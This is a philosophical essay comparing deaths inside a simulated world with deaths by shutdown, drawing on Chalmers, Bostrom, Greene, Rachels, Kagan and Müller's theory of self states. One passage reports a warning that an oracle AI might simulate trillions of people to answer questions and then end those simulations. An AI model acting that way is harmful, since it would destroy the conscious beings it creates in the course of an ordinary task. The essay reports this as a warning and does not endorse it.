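# Deaths inside a simulated world and deaths by shutdown: is there a moral difference?

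## Simulated persons and the two ways they can die

A simulated person is a conscious being with human-like mental abilities whose mind and surroundings both run on a computer. So far such persons exist only in fiction and philosophy, but philosophers ask what anyone would owe them, and part of that question concerns death. A simulated person could die within her world, for example from disease or murder, while that world carries on. She could also die because somebody outside that world switched off the machine. It is not obvious whether these two deaths differ morally, or whether the people in charge of the machine are more to blame for one than the other.

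### A mind and its world on one machine

Computers already simulate galaxies. A program stores the positions, masses and speeds of a galaxy's stars, applies the laws of motion to them, and uses the result as the starting point for the next step. To simulate a person, a programmer would have to do the same for a brain. At each step, the program would use the recorded state of every simulated nerve cell and the signals reaching it to work out whether the cell fires, then update the record. The same calculation would include the person's body and surroundings. For example, light from a simulated lamp would fall on a simulated retina and change the brain's activity, and the person's arm would then reach out and switch off the lamp.

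A recording of that scene would not be a simulation of it. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his book, that computation requires a certain causal and counterfactual structure. Roughly, earlier states must cause later ones, and different earlier states would have led to different later ones. A film of a woman switching off a lamp lacks this structure because no frame produces the next. In a simulation, she would reach further to the left if the lamp stood further to the left.

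A simulated person, in the sense used here, has a simulated brain and no brain or body outside the computer. The guard whom a player shoots in an ordinary video game has no simulated brain. The program stores a moving picture of him, a few rules of behaviour and a number for his health, and when the number reaches zero it shows him falling over. Someone wearing a virtual-reality headset has a brain in her skull, and the computer supplies only what she sees and hears. If the power fails, she is still in her living room. Chalmers distinguishes the headset from the game by immersion, because both present a virtual world but only the headset surrounds its user with one. Immersion applies to visitors, though, and a simulated person is not visiting. The captives in the film *The Matrix* also have living tissue outside the computer, since machines keep their brains in tanks. In *The Simulation Argument*,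 the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) dismisses the film's scenario as ridiculous and contrasts it with one he finds more plausible, in which people live in a computer simulation.

Chalmers holds that the objects and events of a virtual world are real, because a simulation has roughly the same causal structure as the world it simulates. We can set aside much of the dispute over that view when asking whether a death inside such a world is make-believe, like the guard's. If a woman is conscious and simulated pneumonia ends her consciousness, something has happened to her, whether or not simulated pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia.

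### Why a simulated person would count

A being has moral status when its interests count for its own sake. A car has none, so someone who dents it wrongs only the owner. Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) from two premises that simulated people would have moral status. The first is that consciousness confers moral status, so anything able to experience has at least a minimal claim to consideration, while a thing with no capacity for consciousness, now or ever, is a mere object. The second is that a perfect simulation of a human brain would have the same sort of consciousness as the original.

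Chalmers supports the premise about moral status by adapting the trolley problem, which asks whether to steer a runaway vehicle away from some people and into others. In his version, one conscious human being stands on the track ahead and five zombies stand on the side track. Zombies here are near-duplicates of human beings with no inner life. Most of the people Chalmers has polled would steer into the zombies. This suggests that consciousness is relevant to moral status, but Chalmers acknowledges that someone could agree with the majority and still think zombies count for a little. When the choice is between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies, people disagree and he wavers himself.

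For simulated persons, it matters more whether consciousness is enough for moral status. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that a being must also be able to suffer or enjoy things. In *Reality+*, Chalmers disagrees, using the example of a "philosophical Vulcan", a creature that thinks, perceives and pursues goals but never feels pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work, even if the Vulcan did not care whether it lived. Readers may disagree about the Vulcan that does not care, but this makes little difference here, because simulated persons have human-like minds and suffer and enjoy things as humans do, so they meet both Singer's standard and Chalmers's.

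The premise about brain simulation needs its own defence, and Chalmers has long relied on a thought experiment about gradual replacement. Surgeons replace the cells of a working brain, a few at a time, with artificial parts that respond to every signal exactly as the old cells did. The patient behaves as before and reports the same colours and aches. If consciousness disappears during the operation, it either vanishes abruptly when a particular few cells are replaced or fades while the patient sincerely insists that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness remains. A determined critic can still accept that it fades, so the thought experiment makes the premise harder to deny but does not prove it.

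The main dissenting view is that consciousness depends on what living cells are made of and do, so a computer that reproduces only the pattern of their activity does not produce a mind, just as a simulated storm does not make anything wet. If that is right, the inhabitants of even the most detailed simulated world behave like people but are not conscious, and neither kind of death deprives anyone of anything.

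Chalmers lists the impossibility of conscious simulations as one way his version of the simulation argument could fail, though he argues that nobody can know that such simulations are impossible. The moral comparison between the two deaths is therefore conditional on simulated persons being conscious.

Chalmers concludes that simulated humans have the same moral status as ordinary ones if consciousness is all that matters, and he finds it implausible that merely being simulated would lower a person's standing. He therefore holds that nobody may kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. In *Reality+*, he asks readers who balk at letting a human die to spare some computer processes to imagine that our own world is a simulation, and to consider whether its makers would be entitled to kill five of us to save one of themselves.

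### Internal and external death

Suppose a simulated woman, Ana, catches pneumonia. Bacteria multiply in her lungs according to the program's rules of biology, her blood carries less and less oxygen, and her brain activity stops. The computer keeps running, and her neighbours bury her. Ana has died an internal death, one caused by the simulated world's own laws or inhabitants. Her death would also have been internal if a neighbour had stabbed her.

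Suppose instead that Ana is healthy and halfway through a sentence when a technician stops the computer and erases everything on it, including her neighbours. No doctor in her world could have found the cause, because it was outside that world. This is an external death, in which a simulated person ends because something outside the simulated world stops, deletes or ceases to support the computation. The technician is an operator, which means anyone outside the simulated world who made it or can change, pause or stop it. An external death can also happen without an operator's decision, for example if a flood in the machine room destroys the computer.

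These two cases are clear, but others are not, such as a plague that an operator introduces into a world that had none. Authors also share no fixed vocabulary for the distinction. They write of ending a simulation, turning it off or liquidating its inhabitants, and have no agreed term for deaths that the simulated world produces on its own.

### Where the question came from

Fiction writers took up the subject before philosophers did. Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964) describes a city simulated for market research. Its inhabitants are conscious, but only one of them knows that they are simulated. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem came closer to the moral problem in "Non Serviam", a piece in his 1971 collection *A Perfect Vacuum*. Each piece in the collection is a review of a nonexistent book, as Time's *Of Microchips and Men* explains. "Non Serviam" reviews a book by a Professor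 James Dobb on "personetics", the creation of intelligent beings called personoids inside a computer.

The blog post *Personetics* (2005) reproduces some of Lem's details. An experimenter can prepare a world for personoids in a couple of hours. Four to seven personoids are best for the growth of language and culture, though there is room for a thousand. The experimenter can enlarge their world, speed up or slow down its time, and divide, multiply or "liquidate" the personoids. Lem lists killing alongside changing the speed of time, as one of the experimenter's controls.

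The personoids discuss theology. One of them, a philosopher named ADAN, considers what he might owe a creator he has never met, and his answer is the story's title, Latin for "I will not serve". *Personetics* takes Lem to be firm that the created owe their creator nothing, but much less sure what the creator owes them. The review ends with that second question open, as Dobb expects that he will one day have to disconnect the machine and end the personoids' world. Many philosophers will know the story from *The Mind's I*, Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett's 1981 anthology.

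Bostrom's simulation argument starts from the claim that a technologically mature civilisation could run a great many detailed simulations of its ancestors. If even one did so a thousand times, then out of every 1,001 people with lives like ours, 1,000 would be living in a simulation, and nobody could tell from the inside whether they were simulated. At least one of three things must therefore be true: almost no civilisations survive to that stage, almost none that do are interested in running such simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in one. Bostrom does not claim to know which, but he holds that there is a significant probability that his readers live in a simulation.

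The argument concerns probability rather than ethics, but people soon drew practical lessons from it. The economist Robin Hanson advised anyone who might be simulated to be entertaining and praiseworthy, so as not to be turned off. The philosopher Preston Greene suggested in 2019 that it may be better not to find out whether we live in a simulation, since the discovery might prompt whoever runs it to end it. Both wanted to avoid external death, and neither's advice addresses the old age and illness that the same simulators also oversee if the hypothesis is true.

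In *Reality+*, Chalmers asks when it is permissible to create a simulation, when it is permissible to end one, and what responsibilities its creators bear. The answers are easy for simulations without life, and cosmologists start and stop simulations of galaxies without seeking ethical approval. The questions are harder when a simulation contains minds, and some of those minds will usually die inside it long before anyone shuts it down.

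### The island

An invented example helps compare the two kinds of death. A simulated world consists of one island with 8,000 inhabitants, all of them simulated persons. Everyone lives to exactly 80 and then dies of ageing, which the makers built into the islanders' bodies. In each simulated year 100 children are born and 100 people turn 80, so the population stays at 8,000, with 100 people in each year of age.

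The computer simulates one year on the island per outside day. An island day takes a little under four minutes, and a whole life takes 80 outside days. While an operator sleeps for eight hours, about 33 islanders die and as many others are born. Over an outside year, 36,500 islanders die.

If the operator does nothing for 80 days, 8,000 people die internally, at 100 deaths a day. If the operator instead shuts the computer down for good on the first morning, 8,000 people die externally. They are the same people, because nobody alive on the first morning could have lived past the eightieth day. Yet most of us would call the shutdown a catastrophe and the 80 days an uneventful run. Neither the number of dead nor their identity can explain that reaction.

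The shutdown differs from the uneventful run in other ways. It kills most of its victims before they reach 80, it kills everyone at once, it leaves no islanders to follow them, and somebody decided on it. None of these features is essential to external death. If a simulated volcano killed the whole population in an afternoon, those 8,000 deaths would be internal and would look just as catastrophic. And if an operator deleted each islander at the moment when ageing would have killed her, the island would have 100 external deaths a year, and no islander could tell its history from the old one. So the horror of the shutdown may have little to do with where the cause lies. Habit may also make 100 deaths a day look more uneventful than they are. People outside simulations are used to ageing and have nobody obvious to blame for it. The islanders age because of a program written by their makers,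 who could have chosen a lifespan other than 80 years.

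## Sorting deaths by where the cause lies

Anyone judging a death in a simulated world must first ask whether its cause lay inside that world or outside it. The question is ambiguous because "cause" can mean where the chain of events began or what finally ended the person, which could be something that happened to her simulated body or a halt in the computation that produced her. Both were inside Ana's world when she died of pneumonia and outside it when the technician erased her. In other cases, one is inside and the other is outside.

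A workable rule is to sort each death by its immediate cause, and to record separately where the events leading to it began.

### Causes that cross the boundary

Suppose an operator adds an asteroid to the sky above a simulated city. The asteroid then moves under the simulated world's gravity and hits the city a week later. The inhabitants die of burns and falling masonry. These are internal deaths because the computation never stopped. But the operator still killed the inhabitants, so an internal death can be the fault of someone outside the simulation.

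In a closed simulation, which receives no information or intervention from outside after it starts, the operator could not add the asteroid later, but he could include it in the starting conditions, on course to hit in a thousand years. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case. Aliens who wonder why they have met no other civilisations simulate many, from starting conditions that make a catastrophe very likely. They may want to learn how often an arms race between two nuclear powers ends in a war from which nobody recovers. The people in such a world fire the missiles themselves. Turchin and colleagues grant that a simulated catastrophe is formally different from a termination, but they see little difference for the inhabitants.

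The chain of events leading to a death can also begin outside the simulation without anyone acting. Cosmic rays occasionally flip a single bit in a computer's memory. If a flipped bit damaged the record of a simulated man's heart valve and he died as a result, his doctors would be right to put heart failure on the death certificate.

Deaths from a fixed end date are harder to sort. Suppose the program contains an instruction to stop for good at the end of simulated year 500. The instruction resembles a law of that world in that it has been in the same program as the rules of biology since the beginning, and nobody touches the machine on the day. But the laws of a simulated world determine its next state from its present one, whereas the stop instruction ends the calculation and leaves no next state. If the simulated sun burned out in year 500 instead, everyone would freeze, and each stage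 of the freezing would follow from the one before. This difference is a reason to class deaths from the stop instruction as external, with a cause that a programmer fixed 500 simulated years earlier. Perhaps a world's laws could include a last moment, but the programmer chose the date on either description, so the classification should matter little.

A power failure causes external deaths, as a flood in the machine room would. Turchin and colleagues compare it to an alarm clock that ends a dream. They list it among ten reasons a simulation might end. Others are that the simulation has served its purpose, that its inhabitants have realised what it is, and that it has crossed some threshold they could not know about, such as a certain population or amount of suffering. One reason on the list, the "natural end", need not kill anybody, because the operator stops the machine after everyone in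 the simulated world has died.

Turchin and colleagues think the most likely reason for a shutdown is overload, in which a simulated world needs more computing power than its makers can supply. The chain of events then starts inside the simulated world, although the shutdown comes from outside. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, explains how the inhabitants' own science could cause this. If they simulate worlds whose inhabitants run simulations too, all the calculations ultimately run on the outermost computer. A computer that tried to simulate itself, including its simulation of itself, would never finish, which Greene calls the hanging problem. Even a finite stack of simulated worlds could exhaust the outermost computer. Programmers today usually terminate a program that behaves like this, because restarting it is simpler and safer than altering it.

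The makers could instead change the simulated world's physics so that the inhabitants' simulations failed, or change the inhabitants so that they no longer wanted to run any. An article in Scientific American describes how the first change might look from inside the simulation, where people find it inexplicably impossible to simulate a universe, however powerful their computers become. Greene doubts that researchers would make either change, because a history altered that much would no longer help them answer the questions they had built the simulation to study.

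In Greene's main example, an inhabitant's own choice ends her simulation. Margaret, a computer scientist, has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her past life, and the Margaret inside each one cannot distinguish it from the original. To prevent endless nesting, the program terminates any simulation whose Margaret decides to run the program herself. In the other simulations, Margaret lives out a natural lifespan. Margaret wants to see the results, but she cannot tell whether she is the original.

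Greene gives running the program a value of 1 if Margaret is the original and −1 if she is not, and gives refraining a value of 0. Let p be the probability that she is the original, given that she runs it. The expected value of running it is then p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is negative whenever p is below one half. Here p is tiny, because if Margaret would run the program, the original, who reasons as she does, probably ran it too and so created millions of Margarets in the same position. This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the chooser's situation. Causal decision theory, which evaluates a choice only by its effects, may give no stable answer, because Margaret's estimate of the danger changes with what she expects herself to do.

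A simulated Margaret who runs the program dies because of her own decision, and she had good reason to fear that outcome. The cause of her death is still external, because she set off a mechanism that somebody else designed and that stops the computation. Most people who overloaded a simulation would have had less warning than she had. Turchin and colleagues mention the bitcoin network, whose calculations a simulator could not easily approximate, and hardly anyone who mines bitcoin worries about ending the world.

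### Worlds inside worlds

Suppose the islanders build a computer and run a village of 50 simulated persons on it. One evening an islander switches it off for good. For the villagers this is an external death, because something outside their world stopped the computation. But an operator watching the island would class the same deaths as internal, because an islander killed 50 people by flipping a switch on the island.

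An outer world can also destroy an inner one without anybody intending it. In *Why Running Simulations May Mean the End is Near* (2014), the philosopher Émile Torres imagines a war five levels above our world in which a bomb hits the building that houses the computer running the simulation. The soldiers there die in an ordinary war, but everyone in the worlds below dies too, by what Torres calls "a kind of death by transitivity".

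This is a problem for anyone who thinks external deaths are worse in themselves, because the villagers' deaths are one event, which cannot be both worse than a mass murder on the island and exactly as bad as one. Counting only the victims' own world would not help. Villagers killed by other villagers would then die internally and those killed by the islander externally, but we would still need a reason to think that the second group had suffered a greater wrong.

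One answer is that the difference lies in people's duties to each other, which often depend on the position of the person who has them. When a child gets into trouble in a swimming pool, the lifeguard has duties that the other swimmers don't. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contains further examples. Warren Quinn observes that your right to keep the police out of your home is easier to override than your right to keep out other citizens. In Philippa Foot's version of the trolley problem, the driver must choose between killing one person and killing five. Judith Jarvis Thomson keeps the same trolley and the same people on the tracks but replaces the driver with a bystander, who must choose between killing one person and letting five die.

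On this view, the islander who switched off the village was its operator and owed the villagers whatever operators owe. A villager who murdered another would have failed in a neighbour's duties. The operator of the island did not make the village and could at most have intervened. "External" would then be a relative term, like "foreign". Governments have special duties to their own citizens even though everyone is a foreigner somewhere.

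This answer preserves a moral difference, but makes it depend on power, role and past conduct, which don't always match where the cause lies. Suppose an operator puts on a headset, enters the simulated world in a simulated body and stabs a villager with a simulated knife. Her death is internal, but he still has an operator's duties to her. The answer also concerns only what people owe, so it gives the villagers no reason to think their deaths are better or worse for them because somebody describes the event from another world.

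### What usually comes with each kind of death

When people imagine these deaths, they usually imagine several other differences along with the difference in location.

| | Typical internal death | Typical external death |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | One person | Everyone |
| Pain and warning | Often both | Neither |
| Intention | None, unless it is a murder | Somebody decides to stop the machine |
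| Survivors | Family, neighbours, later generations | Nobody in that world |
| Reversibility | Final, as far as anyone inside can tell | Perhaps reversible, if a saved state exists |

None of these features is fixed for either kind of death. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* classifies dangers by how many people they affect and how badly they affect each person. A fatal car crash, a genocide and human extinction all count as terminal but differ in scope. Scope also varies within both kinds of death, as the island's volcano and the one-by-one deletions showed.

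Shutdowns may not be painless either. Turchin and colleagues point out that parts of a computer keep calculating for a few milliseconds after the power goes off, and that simulated time can run much faster than time outside. On the island, which runs 365 times faster, five milliseconds would last just under two seconds. If worlds were nested and each ran a thousand times faster than the one containing it, five milliseconds in the outermost world would last about 83 minutes two levels down, 58 days three levels down and 158 years four levels down. The machine would have to do all that calculation in its last moments, which may be more than it can do. But if it could, and different servers stopped at different times, the inhabitants might first see the stars disappear. If the server that computed sunlight failed long before the ones that computed people, those people could starve, and the shutdown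 would have caused internal deaths.

Whether there are survivors and whether a death can be reversed don't reliably show where its cause lies, either. An anonymous referee suggested to Greene that ending a simulated world might be much less bad than destroying an unsimulated one, because conscious life would continue elsewhere, perhaps including people very like the dead in parallel simulations. Greene replies that the same may be true of an unsimulated world. Many cosmologists think that the observable universe contains other conscious life, and that the whole universe is probably infinite and so contains beings just like us. An operator with a saved state, a stored record from which the computation could resume exactly where it stopped, might be able to undo both Ana's pneumonia and a shutdown.

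We may therefore be reacting to the features in the table. Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, describes a similar confusion about killing and letting die. People often read about terrible killings in newspapers, but when they hear of someone letting another person die, it is usually a doctor acting out of mercy. They learn to think of killing as much worse, but the motives in these cases may explain the whole difference. People have likewise learned about internal death from hospitals and funerals, and about external death mostly from stories in which someone switches off a world.

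### A matched pair

Rachels compares two cases that differ only in whether a man kills a child or lets him die. Smith stands to gain a large inheritance if his six-year-old cousin dies, and he drowns the child in the bath. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he enters the bathroom the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary, but does not have to. Rachels argues that if letting someone die were in itself less bad than killing, Jones could defend himself at least a little by saying that he only let the child die. Rachels thinks this is no defence at all, and concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die does not matter morally.

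The same method can be applied to the location of the cause. Take a simulated world where, unlike on the island, people can die at any age. Ruth and Joan are both 50. At three in the morning, while asleep, each painlessly loses consciousness for good. Ruth dies because an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, bursts in her brain. The operator had watched it grow and could have repaired it with a few keystrokes. Joan dies because the operator deletes the process that computes her mind, leaving a lifeless body for her family to find. In both cases he has bet a colleague that the population will be lower by morning. The two women lose the same years of life, their families grieve alike, and the operator seems to have treated them equally badly.

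The operator allowed Ruth's death but brought about Joan's, so the two cases differ in more than the location of the cause. Two variations remove this other difference. Suppose first that Ruth has no aneurysm, and the operator kills her by editing her blood pressure until an artery bursts. He has now brought about both deaths, one through a cause inside the simulated world and the other through a cause outside it. Or suppose that Ruth has her aneurysm, and a failing memory chip is about to wipe out Joan. The operator could move Joan to a sound chip but leaves her where she is, so he has allowed both deaths. In both variations only the location of the cause differs, and it is hard to see why that should make his conduct better or worse. Whether bringing about a death is worse than allowing one is a separate question.

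The operator's bet may make the comparisons too crude, because a contemptible motive could hide a small moral difference. Fiona Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, quotes Richard Trammell's remark that two different wines may taste the same once both are mixed with green persimmon juice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more sensitive test from Frances Kamm, who asks what we may do to Smith and Jones if it would bring the child back to life. She thinks we may kill Smith but not Jones, so she finds a difference where Rachels found none. Her test does not seem to reveal one between an operator who bursts an artery and an operator who deletes a process, because we may do the same things to either of them to bring his victim back.

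Quinn also points out, about Smith and Jones, that one kind of harm can be harder to justify than another without being any worse when neither is justified. So we should also consider a case where the operator has a good reason. Suppose that five other simulated persons will cease to exist unless he frees the computing capacity that Joan uses. People will disagree about whether he may delete her. But if he may not, it is hard to believe that he may free the capacity by using her world's own biology to kill her, such as by bursting an artery in her brain.

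In *The Additive Fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objects to the method itself. If we conclude from one pair of cases that a factor never matters, we assume that a factor that matters anywhere makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan traces this assumption to the view that each feature of an act counts for or against it separately, and that the act's moral status is the sum. He asks why the features should add up and not, for example, multiply. If they multiply, changing one of them makes no difference when another is zero.

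Woollard's own pair of cases supports him. In the first, a mountain rescuer is driving Alastair and Bryan to hospital for treatment that will save their lives. She sees that a boulder is about to crush Charlie, who is trapped on the hillside, but her passengers will die if she stops to free him. She may drive on. In the second, the boulder is blocking the road, and she can get past only by pushing it towards Charlie. She must not do that. The difference between killing and letting die seems to be decisive in the mountain cases and irrelevant in the bathroom cases, so neither pair can show whether it matters in general.

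In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) discusses a simpler example in the spirit of Kant, in which happiness makes things better if a virtuous person has it and worse if a vicious person does. Brown thinks Kagan's target is only a naive kind of addition. If the value of two facts together were always the sum of their separate values, a fact combined with itself would have twice its value. Since it is still the same fact, every value would have to be zero. A better definition avoids counting the overlap between facts twice, and it is compatible with the Kantian view of happiness. So even someone who thinks values add up cannot assume a factor will make the same difference in every pair.

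The deaths of Ruth and Joan are therefore evidence that the location of the cause makes no difference by itself in cases like theirs, though it might matter in circumstances that the example leaves out. Doctors in Ruth's world could one day learn to find and repair aneurysms, for instance, but no medicine there could protect anyone from deletion. Or the inhabitants may have voted to live with some danger, such as a nuclear power station, and a death from that danger may wrong them less than one from a danger nobody consulted them about. Anyone who thinks external deaths are worse needs to name a circumstance like these and show that location adds something to it. Helplessness alone is not enough, since Ruth's ancestors were as helpless against aneurysms as Joan was against deletion.

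## Whether stopping the machine ends anyone's life

The comparison between Ruth and Joan assumed that both women died. Hardly anyone would doubt that Ruth died when her artery burst. But an operator deleted the process that computed Joan's mind, and whether that ended her life depends on what a simulated person is.

On the ordinary view, a simulated person depends on the running computation as other people depend on their brains. Starting the program brings her into existence, and she has experiences only while the machine carries out the steps that produce them. If the machine stops for good, her life is over. Most people who write about simulations assume this without argument. Markus Müller's *Law without law* (2019) quotes a typical example, a warning about "oracle" AI, a system whose makers allow it only to answer questions. Such a system might simulate human beings to answer questions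 about them, then end the simulations once it had its answers. According to the warning, the simulated people could number in the trillions, so the AI would cause great destruction just by thinking.

There are good reasons to accept the ordinary view that stopping the machine ends Joan's life. Anaesthetics and blows to the head interrupt experience, and experience seems to end when the brain stops working. If a computer does for Joan what a brain does for other people, stopping it should end her experience too. Pauses and saved states complicate this, so suppose for now that nobody ever runs the program again.

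Müller thinks that shutting down some simulations leaves the people in them almost entirely unaffected, contrary to the ordinary view. His mathematical theory implies this.

### A person without a location

Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, introduces the theory with a story about a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain after his death and simulate him on a computer. The patient asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor laughs at him and says that there is a human being now, there will be a computer running a simulation later, and that is all there is to know.

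Müller thinks the patient's question has an answer, even though nobody else could check it. The simulated man will report that he has just woken up, whether he is the patient or a replica with the patient's memories. Physics describes what outside observers would find, which is the same in both cases. Müller's theory therefore takes as basic the question of what someone should expect to experience next, and treats the physical world as something to derive from the answer.

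The theory has two postulates. The first is that a person at a given moment is a self state, an abstract pattern that contains all the information in her at that moment, including her memories and much that she is not conscious of. A human being's self state can be pictured as a very long string of zeros and ones that describes every relevant detail of the brain. The second postulate is that each self state is followed by another at random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. These are the probabilities that an ideal method of induction would assign given a full description of that state.

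Müller thinks a mind is a pattern that isn't tied to a particular brain on a particular planet. Many philosophers would agree that it is a pattern but would say that it is tied in this way. In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), a written debate with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, Müller compares a self state to the number five. Both your hands have five fingers, but it would be a mistake to ask which hand the number is really on. If two computers run the same mind, it is likewise a mistake to ask which of them the person is in. The analogy suggests that stopping a computer does no more damage to the self state than losing a finger does to the number five.

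On this view, starting a simulation does not create a person. The operator only sets up material conditions that represent a self state, which lets people outside share a world with that person. Stopping the machine does not destroy the self state either. That alone does not mean Joan survives, because her self state could exist forever, as numbers do, without her having any further experiences, so her survival depends on the law that determines what comes next.

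### How induction decides what comes next

The law uses a quantity called algorithmic probability. Imagine feeding a computer a program written by tossing a coin, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. A particular program of 10 bits comes up with probability 1/1,024, and a particular program of 20 bits with a probability of about one in a million. In general, a program of length ℓ has a weight of 2^(−ℓ). The algorithmic probability of a string of bits is the total weight of the programs that make the computer print that string first, whatever it prints afterwards:

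M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

To avoid double counting, the sum includes only programs that the computer has just finished reading when it prints the last bit of x.

Strings with short descriptions get high probabilities. A short program can print a million zeros, or the first million binary digits of pi. If you toss a coin a thousand times and write down the results, almost certainly no program much shorter than the list can print it. The million zeros are therefore far more probable than that particular list, even though they are a thousand times longer.

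To predict the next bit, one compares the probabilities of the two possible continuations. Müller (2017), in *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental*, gives the example of an observer who has seen only 1s. Suppose she has seen a million. A program that prints 1s forever is very short. A program that prints a million 1s and then a 0 must encode the number one million, which normally takes about 20 bits, so its weight is lower by a factor of about a million. After n ones, the chance of a 0 is roughly 1/n for most values of n, but it is higher when n has an unusually short description, as 2 to the power of 1,000 does. The exact figures also depend on the choice of computer, and Müller counts a result as a prediction only if it holds for every universal computer, meaning one that can imitate all others.

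Ray Solomonoff proposed this method of prediction in the 1960s. If some computable process generates the bits, the predicted chances almost certainly approach the true ones as the observer sees more bits. Müller turns the method into a law of nature. In his theory, the observer's own state makes the 0 unlikely to happen to her, rather than just giving her a reason to bet against it. Nobody has to do the calculation, and Müller doesn't think that a real computer is doing it.

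Unlike a run of 1s, a human self state holds traces of sunrises, falling objects, conversations and meals. The shortest explanation of all these traces is a world with simple laws and a person living in it, so induction predicts more experiences of the kind such a world would produce. Müller has proved a result of this sort for a simplified version of the theory, the bit model, in which a self state is a string of bits and each new moment adds one bit to the end. For any computable world, the probability is at least 2^(−K) that an observer's chances will come to match the ones she would have if she lived there, where K is the length of the shortest program that generates those chances. Simple worlds have small K, so they are the most likely. Müller can therefore agree with physicists about almost everything that happens in a laboratory.

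### Charlie and the rabbit

In Müller's main example, a computer on your desk simulates a world in which intelligent life has evolved, and you have been watching one of its inhabitants, Charlie. Müller distinguishes two probabilities that she will see the sun rise tomorrow. The third-person chance is the probability that the simulation will show her seeing it. The first-person chance is the probability that her present self state will lead to one in which she sees it. On the ordinary view these are the same. In Müller's theory they could differ, but he proves that in the bit model they converge as a person accumulates information, provided she stays alive and never forgets anything. Charlie's state contains enough information for the two to be nearly equal, so the screen reliably shows you what she experiences.

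Now you interfere by putting a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house. The third-person chance that she will soon be astonished rises sharply. Her first-person chance of this stays the same, because it depends only on her self state, which you have not changed and which contains no hint of a rabbit. So Charlie will probably go on living in her world without one. The astonished woman on your screen is what Müller calls a changeling. She is as conscious as Charlie was and remembers Charlie's life as her own, but she is a very improbable continuation of that life. Nothing on the screen shows that the Charlie you knew has gone.

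Suppose that instead of adding the rabbit you switch the computer off, and that the simulation has been closed, meaning nothing from outside has ever entered it. The Charlie on the screen ceases to exist. But the best explanation of her self state is still her own world with its own laws, in which the world outside the simulation plays no part, and induction predicts that she will go on experiencing her world. Müller compares a closed simulation to a movie rather than a zoo, because destroying a film does nothing to its characters.

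He admits one tiny change. One of the many explanations of Charlie's state is that your world contains a computer that simulates hers. Once you switch the computer off, this roundabout explanation no longer supports her next experience. It had little weight to begin with, however, because describing your world and then finding the computer in it takes more bits than describing Charlie's world directly. If it took 100 more bits, the roundabout explanation would have less than 10^-30 times the weight of the direct one.

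The theory would also change the verdict on Joan. Her operator deleted one person from a world that kept running, which is an intervention like the one with the rabbit. If the theory is right, Joan most probably woke up the next morning as usual, and her family found her alive at breakfast. The relatives whom the operator saw weeping over her body were, in all likelihood, changelings. Their grief would still be real, because changelings are conscious.

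### Torture in a closed simulation

In *Law without law*, Müller asks whether it would be wrong to run a simulation in which someone is tortured. He thinks it would be acceptable in either of two cases. In the first, the simulation shows the person in agony, but her first-person chance of suffering is close to zero, as can happen when her self state is still very simple. In the second, her first-person chance of suffering is high, but no higher than if nobody had run the simulation. He argues that every closed simulation is one of these cases. Once the simulated person's state is complex enough, her suffering follows from the laws of a world that exists as a mathematical structure, and the computer merely displays it. On this argument, running or ending a closed simulation full of torture is ethically unproblematic, much as watching a war documentary or turning it off does nothing to the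 soldiers in it.

Open simulations are different because programmers keep intervening in them or talk to the people inside, which brings patterns from the outside world into those people's self states. The shortest explanation of their experiences then includes the outside world, and what the programmers decide affects the simulated people's first-person chances. Torture in an open simulation is therefore a real crime. Müller advises programmers not to talk to their simulations, and to be nice if they do.

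Many readers will take the conclusion about closed simulations as proof that the argument for it is flawed. Suppose an engineer designs and starts a closed world in which a million conscious people burn for a century. It is hard to believe that he has done nothing wrong.

This reaction does not refute the theory by itself. Müller claims that the burning happens whether or not the engineer presses the button, not that it is painless or doesn't matter. Our conviction that the engineer acted wrongly presumably depends on the belief that nobody would have burned if he hadn't pressed the button, which Müller disputes. Still, someone can reasonably be more confident that the engineer did wrong than that every step in an argument about programs generated by coin tosses is sound. She should then conclude that one of the steps is probably mistaken, even if she can't tell which.

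The theory also has a more awkward internal problem. Suppose Alice is about to hit Bob. Bob's first-person chances depend only on his present state, so nothing she decides now can change them. A world in which she hits him exists as a mathematical structure, and so does one in which she holds back. The reasoning that excused the engineer therefore seems to excuse Alice. Müller's answer is to treat decisions as free for practical purposes and ask what would have happened if Alice had chosen differently. She belongs to the world that explains Bob's experiences, so a different choice would have meant a different world and different chances for him. The engineer is not part of the world he runs, but he wrote its program, and if he had chosen differently he would have written another. It is unclear what justifies letting the mathematical world vary with Alice's choice, in order to blame her, while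 holding it fixed as the engineer's choice varies, in order to excuse him.

The rabbit example raises another problem. If the operator of a closed simulation intervenes for the first time and breaks Charlie's arm, then by Müller's reasoning Charlie most probably carries on with her arm intact, and only a changeling feels the break. The operator would start to hurt the people he watches only after he had intervened enough to make his own world part of the explanation of theirs. Müller accepts that the change from closed to open is gradual and that a little interference may be harmless. But the changeling feels as much pain as Charlie would have. She may be an improbable continuation of Charlie's life, but that seems a poor reason to ignore her pain.

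### Dust

Müller points out that his view resembles the "dust theory" in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). Paul Durham, a simulated copy of a man, takes part in an experiment in which the computer calculates the moments of his experience out of order, at one point backwards. Time still seems to him to run forwards as usual. He concludes that the order and location of the calculations make no difference to a mind, and that a mind may not need a computer at all. In his theory, the random events scattered through the universe, which he calls dust, already contain every pattern, and a mind can assemble itself from them. The characters then launch a simulated world called Elysium, which is supposed to carry on without hardware on Earth.

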